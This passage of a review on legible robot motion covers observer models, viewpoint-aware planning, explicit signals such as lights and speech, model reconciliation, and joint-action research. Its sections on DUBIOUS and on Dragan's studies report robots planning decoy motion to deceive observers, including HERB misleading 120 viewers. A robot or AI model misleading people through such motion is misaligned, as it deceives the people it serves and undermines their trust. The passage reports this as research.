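Dragan and Srinivasa say a key challenge is finding the cost function that each observer has in mind. In the video study, the robot HERB's direct reach had matched expectations no better than its exaggerated one, so the researchers asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and why.

Two people expected the hand to come from the right to avoid the other object, one because HERB's hand is large and the other because they thought a robot would be more careful than a human. A third thought HERB was too inflexible to reach naturally and would move one joint at a time, so that its hand followed two straight lines meeting at a point on the right. The fourth expected a grasp from above, which seemed to suit HERB's hand better. The fifth thought HERB would push against the other object to help it grasp the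 bottle.

Three of the five therefore expected the hand to pass on the right, much as it did in the exaggerated reach, which may be why people found that reach no more surprising than the direct one. But their reasons involve clearance, stiff joints, the shape of the hand and using one object as a support. A single fixed cost function can't represent all these expectations, and an average of them might match nobody's. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the particular person watching.

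Five interviews are too few to show how common each expectation is. People did expect the simple moving dot to go straight to its goal, so a fixed cost function may be good enough for a robot that looks simple. With a more complicated robot, people also have to guess what its body can do. Dragan and Srinivasa note that these guesses affect which goals people consider possible, so one misunderstanding can lead to errors in two parts of the observer model.

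### Learning the observer model from people's guesses

Instead of writing a cost function by hand, a designer can collect people's guesses about a robot's goal and train a model to predict them. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, designed a method for this. A neural network looks at one point on the path and one candidate goal at a time, and gives a number for how strongly that point suggests that goal. Adding up the numbers along the path gives each goal a score s, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

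P(goal i) = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s) over all the goals)

If two goals score 2 and 1, for example, the first has a probability of 73%. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the share of people who chose each goal, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The network receives only the hand's position relative to the goal, so it can be used with any number of goals, wherever they are.

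The researchers tested the method on random paths of a simulated arm reaching for cubes. They trained a separate network to imitate each of four existing legibility formulas, including Dragan and Srinivasa's. They used the formulas to label 100,000 training paths in scenes with two, three, five or six cubes. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 100% in new arrangements, depending on the formula, and from 89% to nearly 100% with four or eight cubes. T-REX, an existing method that learns from which of two paths is better, reached 75% to 88% in these tests.

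The results show that the network can represent several kinds of observer and apply what it has learned to new scenes, but not that it can learn how people interpret motion. The same three researchers found elsewhere that most existing formulas agree only moderately with people's guesses, so a network that copied one of these formulas perfectly would agree only moderately too.

Training on people would also take a lot of data. SLOT-V needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, and T-REX needed about ten times as many. Wallkötter and colleagues accept that 10,000 is too many for people to label, and hope to need fewer by choosing more informative paths. Pooling many people's guesses would produce a model of an average observer, which may not help much with individuals as different as the five who described HERB's reach.

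*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes using a person's interruptions and corrections to learn more about what they expect. The robot first estimates from demonstrations how likely the person is to expect each motion, then multiplies this by the probability that they would let the motion continue without interrupting or correcting it. If two motions are equally common in the demonstrations, but the person interrupts the first 40% of the time and the second 10%, their probabilities become 40% for the first and 60% for the second after rescaling to sum to 100%. People can correct a robot while they work with it, which is easier than recording full demonstrations. However, a person may interrupt a motion because they disliked it, not because it surprised them.

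### Planning for what the person can see

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) addresses the problem of the person at the end of the table. Its planner projects the path and the candidate goals onto a plane facing that person, as if tracing them on a window, and calculates legibility in that flat image. It also accounts for parts of the motion hidden behind objects. In large user studies, people found the planner's motion significantly more legible than motion planned for an observer who could see everything.

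In the end-of-table example, this planner would rate a swing to the right as useless because it hardly changes what the observer sees. But if the two cups overlap completely in the observer's view, no path can distinguish them. *Legible Robot Pointing* (2014) also found, in three user studies, that how much planning for legibility helped depended on the observer's viewpoint, though it never made it harder to tell what a robot was pointing at.

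The restaurant planner in *Legibot* also allows for people who don't see the whole movement. It scores legibility only on the parts of the path within the customer's field of view, and it favors paths that keep the robot in view. All of this relies on the robot knowing where the person is and which way they are facing, and even someone facing the robot may be thinking about something else.

### Several observers with different views

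A path that is legible from one person's viewpoint may be useless from another's. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (February 2026) deals with several observers at once, some of whom should not learn the robot's goal. The paper suggests this could be useful in games or military operations.

The method, called DUBIOUS, gives each observer a region they can see and a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight means that the observer should understand the robot, and a negative one means that they should not. The stated aim is to maximize a sum:

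for each positive observer: weight × legibility
for each negative observer: size of weight × (1 − legibility)

Only the part of the path that an observer can see affects how legible it is to them. To keep a negative observer from learning its goal, the robot can stay out of the region they can see or deliberately deceive them by heading for a decoy goal first.

The table gives legibility scores from the simulations. Higher is better for positive observers and lower is better for negative ones.

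| Observers | Score for | Straight line | DUBIOUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | Positive | 0.440 | 0.452 |
| One negative, decoy path | Negative | 0.440 | 0.266 |
| One of each, partly shared view, avoidance | Positive | 0.438 | 0.540 |
| | Negative | 0.438 | 0 |
| Positive (weight 1) inside the view of negative (−0.25), decoy path | Positive | 0.431 | 0.390 |
| | Negative | 0.442 | 0.400 |
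| Negative (−1) inside the view of positive (0.25), decoy path | Positive | 0.442 | 0.369 |
| | Negative | 0.431 | 0.368 |

The researchers also tried a path planned to be as legible as possible to someone who could see everything. With one positive observer who had a limited view, this path scored only 0.333, well below the straight line, because its exaggerated curve took the robot away from the area the observer could see. DUBIOUS avoided this mistake but improved on the straight line by just 0.012, because it had to move partly toward the wrong goals to stay in view longer.

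The method did best when it could show the positive observer something that the negative one couldn't see. When one observer's view was entirely inside the other's, the positive observer always understood less than when the robot moved in a straight line. In the case where the positive observer had four times the weight of the negative one, the straight line also scored higher on the method's stated aim, with a total of 0.57 against 0.54. This can happen because the planner optimizes a related formula that also rewards belief in the decoy.

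The score of 0 is partly a convention, because the method sets the probability of every goal to zero for someone who has seen nothing, though a real person could still guess correctly. There were no human participants. The simulated observers stood still in an empty space, and the robot already knew their views and motives. A robot that had misjudged someone's view could easily show its goal to the wrong person.

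### Teaching people how the robot moves

The remedies so far improve the robot's model of the person. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa instead showed people how HERB moves so that their expectations would match its behavior. Twenty-five people watched videos of HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 positions on a table. Before and after this training, they looked at a still picture, imagined the reach, and chose which of three videos matched what they had imagined, or answered "none".

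Accuracy rose from 62% to 77% after training, and reached 84% for positions that had appeared in the training videos. But people did not improve on two positions at the edges of the table that the training had left out.

The researchers then trained 24 other people on a less natural motion, in which HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Accuracy rose from 34% to 48%. When the more natural reach was one of the options, people still chose it slightly more often than the real one (48% against 43%).

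More training did not solve the problem. Groups that saw 21 or 29 examples did no better than those that saw 13, and the group that saw 29 did worst. The initial test may also have shown people what to look for. If so, they would learn less from ordinary experience.

Sixteen people stood beside the real HERB, as close as they could while feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the training videos, they stood about 19 centimeters closer than before. On average they judged the safe distance well, but half of them now stood too close. This increase in overconfidence was only marginally significant (p = 0.059), but it suggests that learning about a robot's motion can lead people to trust their predictions before those predictions are accurate enough to keep them safe.

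*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) found that people also adapt to the robot. Over 12 rounds, novices paused less and their movements overlapped more with the robot's. In the early rounds, they paused considerably more when legible motion was slow than when it was fast, but speed made no significant difference when the motion was not legible. How people respond in the first few minutes may therefore be a poor guide to how well a robot's motion will work later.

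### Language models as stand-in observers

A robot could also describe its plan to a large language model and ask how a person would interpret it. This would avoid the need for handwritten cost functions or thousands of human labels. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the idea on 20 written situations, using 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For each situation, the models were given a description of a robot, its goal and its plan, along with the definition of a property such as legibility or explicability, and were asked whether the plan had that property. A hundred people answered the same questions, 20 for each of five types of task.

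With these plain prompts, GPT-4's answers were close to people's. A statistical test found no significant difference, though with so few situations it could have missed a real one.

The researchers then changed the prompts. In one version they added irrelevant details, such as a "Not a Legible Agent" label on the robot, and GPT-4 became less accurate for every property. In another they added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got only 1 of the 20 situations right. This failure is serious because a robot might consult a stand-in observer to find out whether its motion will be clear from where the person is.

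People did better in a video version of one situation, in which a robot picked up a block and stepped toward one of two places. With a clear view, 90% of 20 people judged the motion legible. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% answered "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images answered that it couldn't see the blurred robot, but still got the question about legibility wrong. People were tested on only this situation, so we don't know how they would have handled the other 19 changed prompts.

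Verma and colleagues also asked the same questions ten times and found that GPT-4 switched between yes and no. They report this for the highest randomness setting, where some switching is expected, so this result is weaker evidence than the failure over visibility.

In *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models* (2025), wording also affected the image-and-text model that a robot used to judge whether someone wanted help. The prompt mentioned that the robot's role was to assist people, and the model tended to interpret pictures as showing someone who needed help, whatever the person was doing.

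Nobody seems to have repeated the 20-situation test on models released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent studies are broader. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, examined whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, has a consistent model of how mental states cause behavior. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, had language models make inferences about teammates from the teammates' conversations, then compared these with annotations that people had made using video. Neither study covers how a robot's motion looks to an observer. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so GPT-4's failures are not evidence that a current model would make the same mistakes. Before relying on a current model, a designer could change what the observer in the prompt can see and check that the model's answer changes too.

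### Falling back on simple behavior

A robot will sometimes know little about what a person expects or can see. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, published in October 2026, proposes that the robot should move more predictably as its uncertainty grows. In conditions its designers haven't tested, it should fall back on simple behavior that people recognize. If its motion still leaves them unsure, it should yield or ask.

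In the third-cup example, if the person has only two cups in mind, the swing brings their belief in the true cup to 76% and the direct reach brings it to 61%. If they are also considering the third cup, the swing brings it to 35% and the direct reach to 41%. On average, the swing gives the higher belief unless the robot thinks there is at least a 69% chance that the person has the third cup in mind. But with the direct reach, the true cup is the most probable one in both cases, so a person who acts on their best guess at the halfway point will be right either way. With the swing, they will be wrong if they are considering the third cup. The direct reach is therefore safer when a wrong guess does more harm than a late one.

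The proposal still needs testing, and the interviews about HERB show that people can differ on what "simple" means. A familiar fallback, such as always pulling the arm back to the same position, might be easier to recognize than the most efficient reach. The robot also has to notice that its observer model may be wrong. If it misjudges which cups the person has in mind, it may not find out until they pick up the wrong ingredients.

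## When is it better to signal or explain directly?

A robot that may have misjudged the person watching it can add an explicit signal to its motion, such as a turn light, an arrow projected on the floor, a pointing gesture or a spoken phrase. It can also explain its plan by correcting what the person believes about the robot or its surroundings. But a signal only works if the person notices and understands it, and an explanation takes time to give and to follow.

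### Motion compared with lights, speech and text

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot in situations such as turning or meeting a pedestrian. The robot followed the same path in every video of a given situation. To show what it would do next, it leaned, crouched or moved its arm in some videos, and used lights, displayed text or synthesized speech in others. After each video, people picked the robot's next action from six options.

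| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time. Body movement tripled their accuracy but made them slightly less confident (4.2 on a seven-point scale, down from 4.7). Adding a second, matching signal to lights, speech or text did not make people more accurate.

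The test favored words because the text "TURNING LEFT" is almost identical to the answer "Turn Left", and because the videos showed the display enlarged. Cohen and colleagues also designed the body movements by hand and kept the path fixed, so they did not test motion planned around what an observer would infer.

*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) came closer to such a test. Twelve people walked across a room while a robot crossed their path, intending either to let them go first or to go first itself. In one condition, the robot only avoided collisions. In another, its planner predicted how people would react to its motion, so it slowed down early when it meant to yield. In the third, it could also vibrate a device the person wore. Three short pulses meant the person should go first, and one long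 pulse meant the robot would.

The table shows how often people walked in front of the robot. If they had always understood it, the figures would be 100% when it meant to yield and 0% when it meant to go first.

| Robot's behavior | Robot meant to yield | Robot meant to go first |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 33% | 55% |
| Planned motion | 72% | 50% |
| Planned motion and vibration | 94% | 11% |

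Planned motion helped people recognize that the robot was yielding, probably because slowing down is easy to see, but it made little difference when the robot meant to go first. A robot that keeps its normal speed looks much like one that hasn't noticed the person, so the vibration added the most information in that case. Trust in the robot rose from 3.33 to 4.58 with planned motion and to 6.58 with vibration, on a seven-point scale.

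The participants had learned the two vibration patterns beforehand and practiced ten times with each version of the robot, so the results show how well a signal can work once people know it. The planner penalized every signal by a fixed amount to avoid annoying people. In simulation, it used vibration only when it was unclear who would reach the crossing point first.

### What a signal requires of the person

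Turn lights are familiar from cars, but people don't always understand them on a robot. Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018), in *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, put turn lights on a robot and had it meet people head-on in a hallway. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) reports that the person and the robot got in each other's way 90% of the time. When the robot first made a turn with its light on at the far end of the hallway, in the person's view, the rate fell to 20%. One demonstration taught most people what the light meant, but the robot had to find an opportunity to give it.

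Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, looked for a signal that people would understand without a demonstration. Their robot carried a screen with an animated head that turned toward the side the robot was about to take. The robot signaled 4 meters from the person and changed lanes at 2.75 meters, usually too late for anyone to react to the lane change itself. People interpreted the head more easily than turn lights. However, each person met the robot only once, so the experiment doesn't show which signal works better after practice. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) describes an earlier comparison with the opposite result, in which people felt more comfortable passing a robot with indicator lights than one that used gaze, and better understood where it was going.

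*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which a wheeled robot signaled with either its lights or a small humanoid robot riding on top, which could speak, point and turn its head. In the study, 97 people watched videos online and 139 saw the robot in a museum. When the robot was about to turn, 33% recognized this from a sweeping yellow light, compared with 77% when the humanoid pointed and said "Turning left". When the robot had an error, 77% recognized it from a flashing red light and 91% from the humanoid. This gap was much smaller, presumably because red is a common warning color.

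The robot also flashed red when something blocked its path. Most people took this to mean an error, as intended, but the light didn't show them what to do about it. The humanoid asked them to clear the obstacle, and fewer people classified this as an error. But someone who hears a request for help may reasonably choose "tried to get attention" instead, so the scoring understates the value of speech.

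People answered correctly 65% of the time online but only 35% in the museum, and accuracy fell most for the lights. Some of this drop may be due to the procedure. Online participants could replay the videos, while museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30 and from different angles.

Where a signal appears also matters. *Robot Intent Signaling*, a project summary, describes a tabletop study by LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues of three light signals and three motion signals. People tended to find the light closest to the workspace the most noticeable and least confusing. A projector can put the signal on the floor where the robot will drive. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) reviews studies in which people usually recognized a robot's route quickly from projected arrows and preferred arrows to lines.

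| Channel | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Legible motion | A view of the right part of the movement, and an idea of the possible goals |
| Lights | A view of the light, and knowledge of the code |
| Projected path | A view of the floor, in light dim enough for the projection to show |
| Gaze or pointing | A view of the head or arm from a useful angle |
| Speech | Enough quiet to hear it, and a shared language |
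| Text | A readable display, time to look at it and a shared language |
| Vibration | A wearable device, and knowledge of the code |

Light codes are harder to learn when manufacturers use different ones. *Human-Robot Communication* notes that the same combinations of light features can stand for different robot states, and recommends standardizing them.

### Motion first, speech as a backup

A robot can also begin with motion and speak only if that fails. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Proactivity* with 30 people who walked toward one of four places to hand an object to a robot. The visual signal was the robot's own movement, which it used to suggest a different meeting place, not just to show where it was going.

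Each person did four trials with each of three behaviors. The reactive robot headed for the person's current position, and the anticipatory robot headed for where it predicted they would be. The proactive robot aimed for a point between two places:

target = γ × place nearest the robot + (1 − γ) × place the person seems to be heading for

The weight γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and depends on the directions the person and the robot would have to travel. If the person kept heading toward a less efficient place, the robot could slow down and ask them to choose.

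In 54% of the proactive trials that the researchers classified, the person changed course toward the robot's preferred place without being asked. In another 30%, the robot went to the person's choice, and in the remaining 16% it had to ask. People rated the anticipatory and proactive robots higher than the reactive one for fluency and doing the right thing at the right time. One participant at first thought the proactive robot was going to the wrong place, then realized it was guiding them.

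The proactive trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average, so the study doesn't support the researchers' claim of greater efficiency. The study didn't test having the robot speak from the start, which might have avoided much of that delay. People's changes of direction are also weak evidence of understanding, because someone who has to hand over an object may just follow the robot.

### Finding the facts that make a plan look reasonable

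A robot can signal what it will do, but the person may still think the action is a mistake. Explicable planning changes the plan to match what the person expects. Model reconciliation keeps the robot's best plan and corrects the person's model of the robot until the plan makes sense to them.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* illustrates this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the requirement thinks tucking is a wasted step. The robot only needs to tell them that it can't drive unless its arm is tucked.

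To find such an explanation, the software starts with the person's model and changes one fact at a time to match the robot's model. After each change, it checks whether the robot's plan is at least as good as any other plan in the changed model. It tries single facts first, then pairs, then larger sets, so the first set that works is also the smallest.

The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose they later find out that Fetch must also crouch before driving, but don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The plan will then seem to be missing a step. A fuller explanation would say that driving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. It would hold whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

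The search assumes the robot knows what the person believes and the person can work out the best plan from those beliefs. It can also be slow, because every combination of facts creates a new planning problem, and ten differences between the two models allow 1,024 combinations. In 2017 tests on two standard planning tasks, a related search took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes with ten differences.

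### Choosing between a costlier plan and a longer explanation

That related search comes from Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*. It chooses the plan and the explanation together by minimizing a sum:

number of facts explained + k × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's cheapest plan)

The weight k sets how much the robot's extra effort counts compared with explaining one more fact. The chosen plan must also be the best one in the person's corrected model.

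In the earlier storeroom example, going through the yard takes the robot 5 units of time and unlocking the door takes 7, but the person doesn't know that the door is locked. Suppose they know about the yard but think unlocking is as quick as any other action. If the robot tells them only that the door is locked, they will expect it to unlock the door and take 4 units in total. To make the yard look best, the robot must also explain that it is slow with the keypad.

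The robot can therefore unlock the door and explain one fact, for a sum of 1 + 2k, or go through the yard and explain two facts, for a sum of 2. It goes through the yard if k is above 0.5, that is, when explaining a fact counts for less than 2 units of the robot's effort. It does not need to mention a broken lift that affects neither plan.

A robot's actions can also replace some of its explanations. Anyone who watches the robot unlock the door learns that it was locked, so this plan needs no spoken explanation, and the robot should choose it unless k is above 1. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a planner that treats explanations as actions in the plan and tracks what the person learns from the other actions. The book's most general formula also lets the robot leave a plan partly unexplained, but adds a penalty for how odd the plan still looks.

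Chakraborti and colleagues tested the trade-off with 27 people who played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. The players saw a plan on an outdated map and judged whether it was the best plan. They earned points for correct answers and took a small penalty for viewing an explanation, which listed changes to the map.

| Plan | Average facts to explain | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
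| Robot's cheapest plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the person expected | 0 | 16 |

Explaining one fact saved the robot much more effort than explaining the rest. On these averages, the balanced plan is the best choice if explaining a fact is equivalent to between 2 and 7.5 units of the robot's effort. This range is only a rough guide because the averages come from different numbers of trials and sometimes different maps.

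Balanced plans needed shorter explanations than the plans that were best for the robot, but the players asked for explanations about as often with both. Even when a plan was the best one on their own map, they asked about a third of the time, perhaps because they lost more for a wrong answer than for an explanation. The study counted the facts in each explanation but didn't measure how hard they were to understand, and the players never had to coordinate with the robot.

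### Matching the method to the situation

A robot that meets a stranger briefly has no time to teach a signal code or correct the person's model of it. Motion is a good default because people can interpret it without training. In a hallway, for example, the robot can move aside early to show which side it will pass on. If its motion would look like ordinary driving, as when it means to go first, a short phrase or a pointing gesture is likely to be clearer.

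Long partnerships make codes and explanations more worthwhile, because people learn them once and use them repeatedly. Suppose explaining that the storeroom robot is slow with the keypad takes 10 units of effort, and going through the yard saves 2 units per delivery. After five deliveries, the savings equal the effort of explaining. Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest that a robot with new abilities could introduce them gradually and otherwise keep to its familiar behavior, even if that is less efficient.

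On a noisy site, speech is unreliable, and workers may be too busy to watch the robot. Vibration can still reach them, and an employer can issue vibrating devices and teach the patterns, which isn't practical for passersby. Lights also work in noise if people can see them and know what they mean.

When people can't see the reason for a robot's plan, what the robot should tell them depends on what they have to do. A coworker who only needs to stay out of the way can manage with "I'm going through the yard". Someone who can override the robot also needs the reason. A person driving Fetch who thinks tucking the arm is unnecessary might skip it, and the robot could fall over.

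## How much modeling must the person still do?

Explanations help when people cannot make sense of a robot's behavior on their own. Even when the robot's motion alone is enough to understand it, people still do part of the reasoning.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes communicating through actions as layers of reasoning, each built on the one before. The simplest actor pursues a goal without considering who might be watching. A literal observer assumes the actor is doing this and infers the goal that the action would serve efficiently. An actor who wants to be understood predicts what a literal observer would conclude from each possible action, and chooses with that in mind. A signal-aware observer ("pragmatic" in the paper) knows the actor chooses this way and takes it into account when inferring the goal. The layers could go on forever, but in practice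 a few are enough to predict what people do.

Legible motion is designed to show a robot's goal to an observer who takes the motion at face value. At the tea counter, swinging right is an inefficient way to reach the left-hand cup, whatever caused the movement, so the person can correctly infer which cup the robot is reaching for without knowing that it is signaling.

Coordination can therefore succeed without common knowledge of the robot's intention. Something is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Ho and colleagues think that people demonstrating something to each other depend on a shared understanding that the demonstrator means to convey something. A legible reach can work without that understanding. In the tea experiment, it helped people recognize the cup sooner, but they were barely more inclined to think the robot was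 reasoning about them.

### Two observers and three cups

An invented example shows what a person gains by knowing that the robot exaggerates. Three cups stand in a row, close enough together that a direct reach for any of them looks much the same at first. The person notices only whether the arm starts by bending left, going straight or bending right. An efficient robot that ignores its observer would start in these ways:

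| Robot's goal | Bends left | Goes straight | Bends right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| Middle cup | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Right cup | 5% | 60% | 35% |

A literal observer applies Bayes' rule to this table. If all three cups are equally likely beforehand and the arm bends right, the probability of the right cup is 0.35 / (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.35), or 70%. If the arm goes straight, the probability of the middle cup is only 40%, which is little better than a guess.

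A robot that wants to be understood plans around those beliefs. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), model such an actor with this formula:

P(path | goal) ∝ P(goal | path)^α

The right-hand side is the literal observer's belief in the true goal after seeing the path. A larger α makes the actor pick the clearest path more reliably. With α at 2, a robot going for the right cup bends right 83% of the time and goes straight 15% of the time. A robot going for the middle cup goes straight 67% of the time.

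A signal-aware observer applies Bayes' rule to these new probabilities. The table gives both observers' beliefs in the left, middle and right cups, in that order.

| What the arm does | Literal observer | Signal-aware observer |
|---|---|---|
| Bends left | 70%, 20%, 10% | 82%, 16%, 2% |
| Goes straight | 30%, 40%, 30% | 16%, 69%, 16% |
| Bends right | 10%, 20%, 70% | 2%, 16%, 82% |

Both observers make the same best guess in every case, so the robot doesn't need to know which kind of observer it has. They differ most when the arm goes straight. The signal-aware observer reasons that a robot going for either outer cup would probably have bent toward it, so the middle cup is the likely goal. People make similar inferences in conversation. In an example from *Communication in Action*, a friend who says they ate some of the pizza implies that some is left, because otherwise they would have said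 they ate all of it.

This extra inference can mislead someone who has learned to read the robot's signals if the robot stops exaggerating without warning. Suppose it reaches directly for the right cup, perhaps because it cannot determine what the person can see and has fallen back on simple motion. The literal observer assigns the right cup a 30% probability, but the signal-aware observer assigns it only 16%.

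### Do people make and read such signals?

*Showing versus Doing* tested whether people change their own behavior as the formula predicts. Sixty people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals, and the researchers analyzed data from 59. Some participants only had to reach the goal. Others had to show a partner where it was, and earned a bonus based on how well the partner did. For two of the goals, one route pointed more clearly to the goal than another route of the same length. Those showing the goal took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others (p < 0.001).

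They did this even though the partner would see the whole route, including where it ended. People showing the third goal also swerved more often, which the model had not predicted. The researchers suggest that a swerve may emphasize that the next move goes straight to the goal. People evidently exaggerate for an audience, though not always as a planner would.

*Communication in Action* also tested how people read such behavior. Demonstrators crossed a grid of colored tiles, some of which lost them points. Those asked to show a partner which colors were safe detoured over several safe colors, while the rest mostly took efficient routes. Other people then watched one of these routes and judged which colors were safe. The researchers told some observers that the demonstrator was communicating and told the others nothing.

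Seeing a route made to show something multiplied people's odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5, while being told that the demonstrator was communicating multiplied them by only 1.14. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 78% of the time with the first and 73% with the second. People could therefore get most of the benefit from the route itself, without being told about the demonstrator's intention.

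The experiment may understate the value of knowing that a demonstrator is communicating, because some observers who were told nothing may have guessed it. Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer that was unsure whether the demonstrators were communicating, and it could partly infer this from their routes. People might likewise infer from a robot's wide swing that the movement is meant to communicate. Both studies used human demonstrators on a screen, so they support the account of how signals work more than any prediction about robot arms.

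### How people coordinate without much mindreading

Research on joint action, in which people coordinate to bring about a shared result, also suggests that a partner needs to know little. In *A minimal architecture for joint action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) give the example of two people lifting a picnic basket by its two handles. Each has to keep track of the goal, getting the basket into the car, and of their own task, raising one handle. Each also has to realize that their task alone won't achieve the goal. They don't have to represent what the other person is doing, or even think of the other as someone with intentions. The researchers write this as "ME + X", where X could be a person or some other force.

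They also describe "coordination smoothers", ways of behaving that make coordination simpler, such as exaggerating a movement or making one's actions less variable. Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011), in *Making oneself predictable*, found evidence that people make their actions less variable when pairs try to press keys together or in quick succession. Their timing was more regular than when they did the task alone, and the more regular it was, the better they coordinated. That link disappeared when people did separate tasks side by side.

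People may choose between the two methods based on what their partner can see. *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination* (Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 16 pairs moved cursors to a target and tried to arrive at the same moment. They did this once with a partition between them and once when they could see each other's movements. The table also shows how they moved when doing the task alone, before and after the joint task.

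| Condition | Variation in movement time | Area between path and straight line | Gap between arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, before | 152 ms | 115 cm² | |
| Together, partner hidden | 108 ms | 115 cm² | 119 ms |
| Together, partner visible | 125 ms | 125 cm² | 109 ms |
| Alone, after | 111 ms | 120 cm² | |

When people could see each other, they curved their paths more, although both already knew the target. When they couldn't, they relied on steady timing, and the gap between arrivals was not significantly larger. Practice could account for much of the steadiness, since people were almost as steady when they did the task alone at the end. Vesper and colleagues reply that pairs with steadier timing arrived closer together, a link that appeared in the 2011 study only among people trying to coordinate.

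A robot can also offer steady timing. In an experiment described in *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action*, people timed their key presses more predictably when they wanted to help a partner respond quickly, and the partner did respond faster. Predictable timing had a similar effect when a schematic hand replaced the person, so the benefit evidently didn't depend on subtle cues from a human partner. Steady timing suits repeated tasks in which the person knows what will happen and only needs to know when, but it doesn't help them predict which of two cups the robot will take.

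People can coordinate with little mindreading, but they may not usually do so. Vesper and colleagues review experiments in which two people did separate tasks side by side, and each kept track of the other's task even though this made their own performance worse. A person working with a robot may also think about its task when they don't have to. In the tea experiment, some people who had already recognized the cup looked back at the robot to check.

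### Judging whether the robot will succeed

A legibility score does not measure whether the robot can reach its goal, whether it chose the right goal, or why it chose that goal. A person who is certain that the arm is reaching for the right-hand cup may still have to judge whether it will drop the cup or has misread the order.

The 2025 study *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested whether clearer motion helps with such judgments. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm during 64 attempts to put a colored shape into the hole of the same color. They could push the arm toward the right hole whenever they thought it was about to fail. The robot was either competent, set to succeed in 75% of its attempts, or incompetent, set to succeed in 25%. Its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading, and ten people worked with each combination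 of competence and motion.

The researchers expected legible motion to help people correct the robot earlier and better judge when it needed correcting. They found no significant evidence of either. One possible reason is that half of the planned failures missed every hole. A path that distinguishes one hole from another doesn't necessarily show that the arm will miss them all. The groups were also small, so the researchers could have failed to detect a moderate benefit.

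The robot's competence changed how people corrected it. According to the paper, people failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's planned failures, compared with 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. They needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. When the motion was legible or predictable, they also intervened earlier with the competent robot. This was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

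However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. The incompetent robot was set to fail 48 times, so missing 11.3% of these failures would leave about five uncorrected. About 16 successes would also go uncorrected, so failures would make up roughly a quarter of all uncorrected attempts, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%. If the labels "competent" and "incompetent" are swapped throughout these results, the calculation gives about 4% and 9%, close to the reported values.

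The labels may therefore have been reversed during the analysis. If so, people overlooked more of the competent robot's failures and interfered more with the incompetent robot's successes, as the researchers had predicted. The direction of the effect is uncertain until someone checks the data. Either way, people's corrections depended on how capable they thought the robot was, and making its goal clearer did not noticeably improve their judgment.

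### When clear motion is dishonest

A planner can also use its observer model to deceive. Dragan describes three ways to do this when there are two possible goals. The robot can make the decoy goal seem as likely as possible, which is the same as minimizing its legibility. It can also make both goals seem as close to equally likely as possible, or alternate between suggesting one and the other.

In an online test with 313 people and a simple moving disc, heading for the decoy misled people most, and keeping the goals equally likely came second. Dragan then had 120 people watch the robot HERB reach for one of two bottles. They guessed wrong much more often when it used the decoy strategy than when it reached directly (p < 0.0001). Some of the people it fooled reasoned just as a literal observer should, explaining that its first movement would have been inefficient if it were going for the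 other bottle.

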